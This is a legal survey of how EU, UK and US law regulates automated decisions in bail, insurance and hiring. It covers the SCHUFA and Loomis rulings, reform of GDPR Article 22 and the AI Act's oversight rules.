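### When does a score become a decision?

In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice narrowed the exemption that the word "solely" seems to give decision support under Article 22. A German lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. The agency described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and said that its customers made the decisions.

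The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would owe the woman no explanation, and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

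The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, which settled the dispute over whether the article creates only a right to object.

After SCHUFA, decision support can count as automated decision-making in Europe if the decision-maker "draws strongly" on it. The Court gave no figure for "strongly". In the American hiring case, Workday's defence is that it only supplies software. That would be harder to argue in Europe if employers nearly always rejected the people its tools scored badly. The test would probably not cover the judge in Dane County, who rejected almost half of the recommendations for cash bail. But a very accurate tool may come under Article 22 just because staff have good reason to follow it.

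National courts also look at what the human actually did. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, an article on the German news site Netzpolitik, describes four Uber drivers who challenged the company for deactivating their accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had been involved, but in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found their role little more than symbolic and treated most of the deactivations as automated.

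### What an explanation must contain

In February 2025, the Court of Justice considered people's right to an explanation of automated decisions in Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit check had found that she couldn't afford it. She relied on Article 15 of the GDPR, which lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision.

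The judges held that she was entitled to know, in terms she could understand, which of her personal data the company had used and how. Neither a mathematical formula nor a technical description of every step would be enough. The company might comply by telling her how far different data would have changed the result. If it claims that the answer would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

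Suppose a European driver pays more for insurance because of late credit card payments. If the price counts as a significant automated decision, she could ask what it would have been if she had paid on time. Vredenburgh thinks people are owed a similar kind of explanation. The answer would help her decide whether to object, but nobody would have to consider why she had paid late.

### Has the EU changed Article 22?

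Article 22 has not changed as of December 2026, although the EU is debating a reform. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The proposal dropped the words about a right "not to be subject to" automated decisions and listed when a decision "may be" automated. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

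Another change would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. An insurer would no longer risk a finding that automation was unnecessary because its call-centre staff could have decided instead.

Member state governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, seem to have resisted the first change more than the second. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early Council text that appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 alone. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a later draft from May, restores the right not to be subject to automated decisions. But its explanatory notes still say that companies may automate a decision a human could have made, and should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods.

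The EU Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, according to *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. Talks on the final text can begin only once the European Parliament has adopted its own position (Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*).

A less noticed part of the package could limit people's right to see their own data, which may matter as much to those who want to contest a decision. Six Uber drivers used this right to find out how the company's systems affected their work, and the Amsterdam court upheld their claims in 2023. Researchers at the European Trade Union Institute, who reexamined such cases under the Commission's proposal, argue that an employer could resist a request by claiming that the worker wanted evidence for an employment dispute, not to protect her data. Lewis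 Silkin explains that under the Council's narrower version, a company could treat a request as excessive if it can demonstrate "an abusive intention", for example where someone sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems as well as the decisions made with them. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that a person can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, some uses in criminal justice, and pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but not for car insurance.

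Article 14 places a duty on the company but gives the person affected by the decision no right to speak to the overseer. A job applicant may never know whether the company fulfilled that duty. Under Article 86, she can demand an explanation from an organisation that makes a decision based on a high-risk system's output, if she believes the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, this right applies even when a human made the final decision.

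Neither article helps her much yet. Companies complained that they lacked technical standards and guidance, and in July 2026 the EU published amendments that delay many of the duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that in fields such as employment and justice, the rules on classifying high-risk systems, the requirements for those systems and the duties of their operators now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Article 14 is among the delayed requirements.

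Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the amendments did not postpone, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A rejected applicant who demanded an explanation today could expect the employer to reply that its system does not yet legally count as high-risk.

### Britain after its 2025 reform

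Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, British companies have generally been free to automate significant decisions without relying on one of the old exceptions. The tighter limits still apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

In return, the organisation must tell people about a significant automated decision, let them comment on and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Denials that a doctor merely clicks through should therefore count as solely automated, although regulators and courts have yet to decide how much more a reviewer must do.

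Britain has in effect replaced its ban on automated decisions, which had exceptions, with a right to contest them. Previously, an employer needed a specific justification for rejecting a job applicant automatically, even if she never objected. Now it usually only has to follow the required procedure.

### State v. Loomis

The United States has no general federal law like Article 22, so challenges to risk scores have relied on the constitutional right to due process. In the best-known case, Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting in 2013. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when refusing probation and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

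Loomis argued that he couldn't check the score because its maker kept the method secret. He also argued that a score based on how other people behaved denied him an individualised sentence, and that it was wrong to take his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal in 2016. The justices pointed out that he could check the answers and public records that went into the score. They accepted that a sentence determined by COMPAS alone would raise a due process problem, but the judge had considered other facts about him.

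Under the ruling, Wisconsin judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports that contain a score must carry warnings, including that the score describes groups rather than individuals and that some studies have found it may rate minority offenders unfairly. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

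Loomis gives defendants only modest protection, though it is often cited against algorithmic sentencing. A defendant in Wisconsin has a right to a judge who does more than follow the score, but not to one who hasn't seen it. An appeal court will also have trouble telling whether the judge had other reasons before seeing the score or found them afterwards to support it. The ruling binds only Wisconsin courts and concerns sentencing, so it affects bail only indirectly.

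### New rights in American states

Some American state privacy laws let consumers opt out of automated profiling for important decisions. Most of these laws exclude job applicants and employees, and many exempt insurers, so they offer little protection in hiring or insurance.

California's privacy agency has written broader rules, which businesses must follow from January 2027. They cover significant decisions about jobs, health care, housing, education and loans when software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses must tell people about such a system before using it and normally let them opt out. But a business can refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the result.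 An employer can also refuse it for a hiring tool that works as intended and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An earlier draft also covered insurance and criminal justice, but the agency dropped both.

California protects employees more than job applicants. Its 2026 ban stops employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone. This fits the view that an employer owes more to its employees than to applicants.

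Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have given people who were refused a job, a loan or a home an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026, then rewrote it with a start date of January 2027. The new version requires human review of a bad outcome only as far as is commercially reasonable, which may let a small company avoid the duty altogether.

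States have gone furthest in health insurance. Since 2025, California has required a doctor or other qualified clinician to make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Any software used in the decision must take account of the patient's own history and may not rely only on data about groups. Texas bars insurers from using an automated system to make such a refusal, even in part. Arizona requires the insurer's medical director to review each refusal personally and use independent judgement.

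These laws apply only to refusals, so insurers can still automate approvals. They apply whether or not the patient objects, which matters because few people appeal. State rules generally don't cover Medicare Advantage or the plans that large employers fund themselves. Federal rules separately require Medicare Advantage insurers to consider each patient's circumstances and to have a suitable health professional review a refusal. None of these laws sets how long the clinician must spend on a file, and the evidence on human reviewers suggests that this matters a great deal.

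### Laws that reserve judging for humans

Italy has one of the clearest bans on automated judging. Its AI law of September 2025 lets courts use software, but only a magistrate may decide what the law means, what the facts are and what order to make. A defendant can't waive this requirement. Virginia passed a narrower law the same year. It requires a human to make decisions on pretrial release, sentencing and parole, and forbids basing them solely on an AI tool's recommendation.

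Both laws guarantee that a human decides, but not that the person affected gets a hearing. A magistrate in Rome could comply by reading a file. In bail cases, the right to a hearing comes mostly from much older law. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, signed in 1950, gives anyone arrested on suspicion of a crime the right to come promptly before a judge or similar officer. In *Schiesser v. Switzerland* (1979), the European Court of Human Rights held that this officer must personally hear the arrested person and review the reasons for and against detention. A fully automated bail court would clearly breach this rule, and a human who decided everything on paper probably would too.

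American constitutional law requires less for the first decision after an arrest. In *Gerstein v. Pugh* (1975), the US Supreme Court required a neutral magistrate to confirm that there was good reason to hold a person arrested without a warrant, but did not require a hearing. That helps explain how Utah judges can make a first decision from a file. A later hearing can give defendants much more protection. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Court upheld the federal law on detaining dangerous defendants partly because it gave them the right to a lawyer and to testify, and required the judge to give written reasons.

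### A new international human right?

Shany (2023), in *Digital Rights and the Outer Limits of International Human Rights Law*, wants to add a right to a human decision to international human rights law. He distinguishes old rights that courts can reinterpret for the internet, such as free expression, from new rights with no close equivalent offline, such as freedom from automated decisions. He says this freedom is meant to protect people from arbitrary, unaccountable power and to let them exist as more than data.

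In *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, Shany (2023) bases his argument for recognizing the right on how earlier human rights gained acceptance. He looks for moral claims, an analysis of the problem that the right would solve, and broad political support. Lawmakers have made many moral claims, including that software lacks empathy and replaces people with their "data shadows", and have pointed to how fast AI is spreading. Shany concedes that they have said much less about broad support across nations, but expects this to change as more countries adopt such laws. An African Union treaty containing a version of the right took effect in June 2023, and China's data law of 2021 lets people reject a significant decision that software made alone. Convention 108+, the Council of Europe treaty, had 31 of the 38 ratifications it needed when he wrote.

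The right would also have to bind companies, because insurers and employers make so many of the decisions. Shany argues that states have a duty to protect people from companies as well as from officials. In a later white paper, which the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *AI Bill of Human rights* summarises, he lists the right as one of seven. It would let people opt out of fully automated decisions on important issues and keep access to human oversight and human contact.

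Huq's objections to a general right apply to this proposal too. *The right to human decision* raises the practical problem that treaty drafters would have to separate human decisions from machine ones as the two become harder to tell apart. Shany describes his criteria as mostly descriptive. They can show that lawmakers have justified this right as they justified earlier ones, but a critic can accept that and still think the justification is bad.

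Countries also agree on less than a list of endorsements suggests. China lets people reject some automated decisions, the EU prohibits many of them outright, and Convention 108+ requires only that a person's views be considered. A treaty that all these countries could sign might contain little more than a right to contest automated decisions.

Events since 2023 give Shany's prediction mixed support. Britain has loosened its general rule, the European Commission has proposed loosening the EU's, and Colorado weakened its guarantee before it took effect. Over the same period, Italy reserved judicial decisions for magistrates, and several American states required clinicians to make insurance refusals on medical grounds. Lawmakers seem more willing to require a human for particular kinds of decisions than to give everyone a general right to one.

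### Bail, insurance and hiring compared

The table lists the main protections in December 2026, including some that have not yet taken effect.

| | European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | Prompt hearing before a judge or similar officer. Italy reserves the decision for a magistrate. | The same prompt hearing, under the same convention. | A magistrate must confirm the grounds for holding someone arrested without a warrant, but may do so on paper. Virginia requires a human decision on release. |
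| Insurance | Ban on significant automated decisions, with exceptions. Under the contract and consent exceptions, a human must reconsider on request. | Automation generally allowed, with human intervention on request. | Some states require a clinician for medical refusals. No general right to a human for prices, though many states allow exceptions for events such as job loss. |
| Hiring | The same ban and exceptions. Human oversight of high-risk tools from December 2027. | Automation generally allowed, with human intervention on request. | No general right. California has a limited opt-out from January 2027, and Colorado a qualified right to human review from the same month. |
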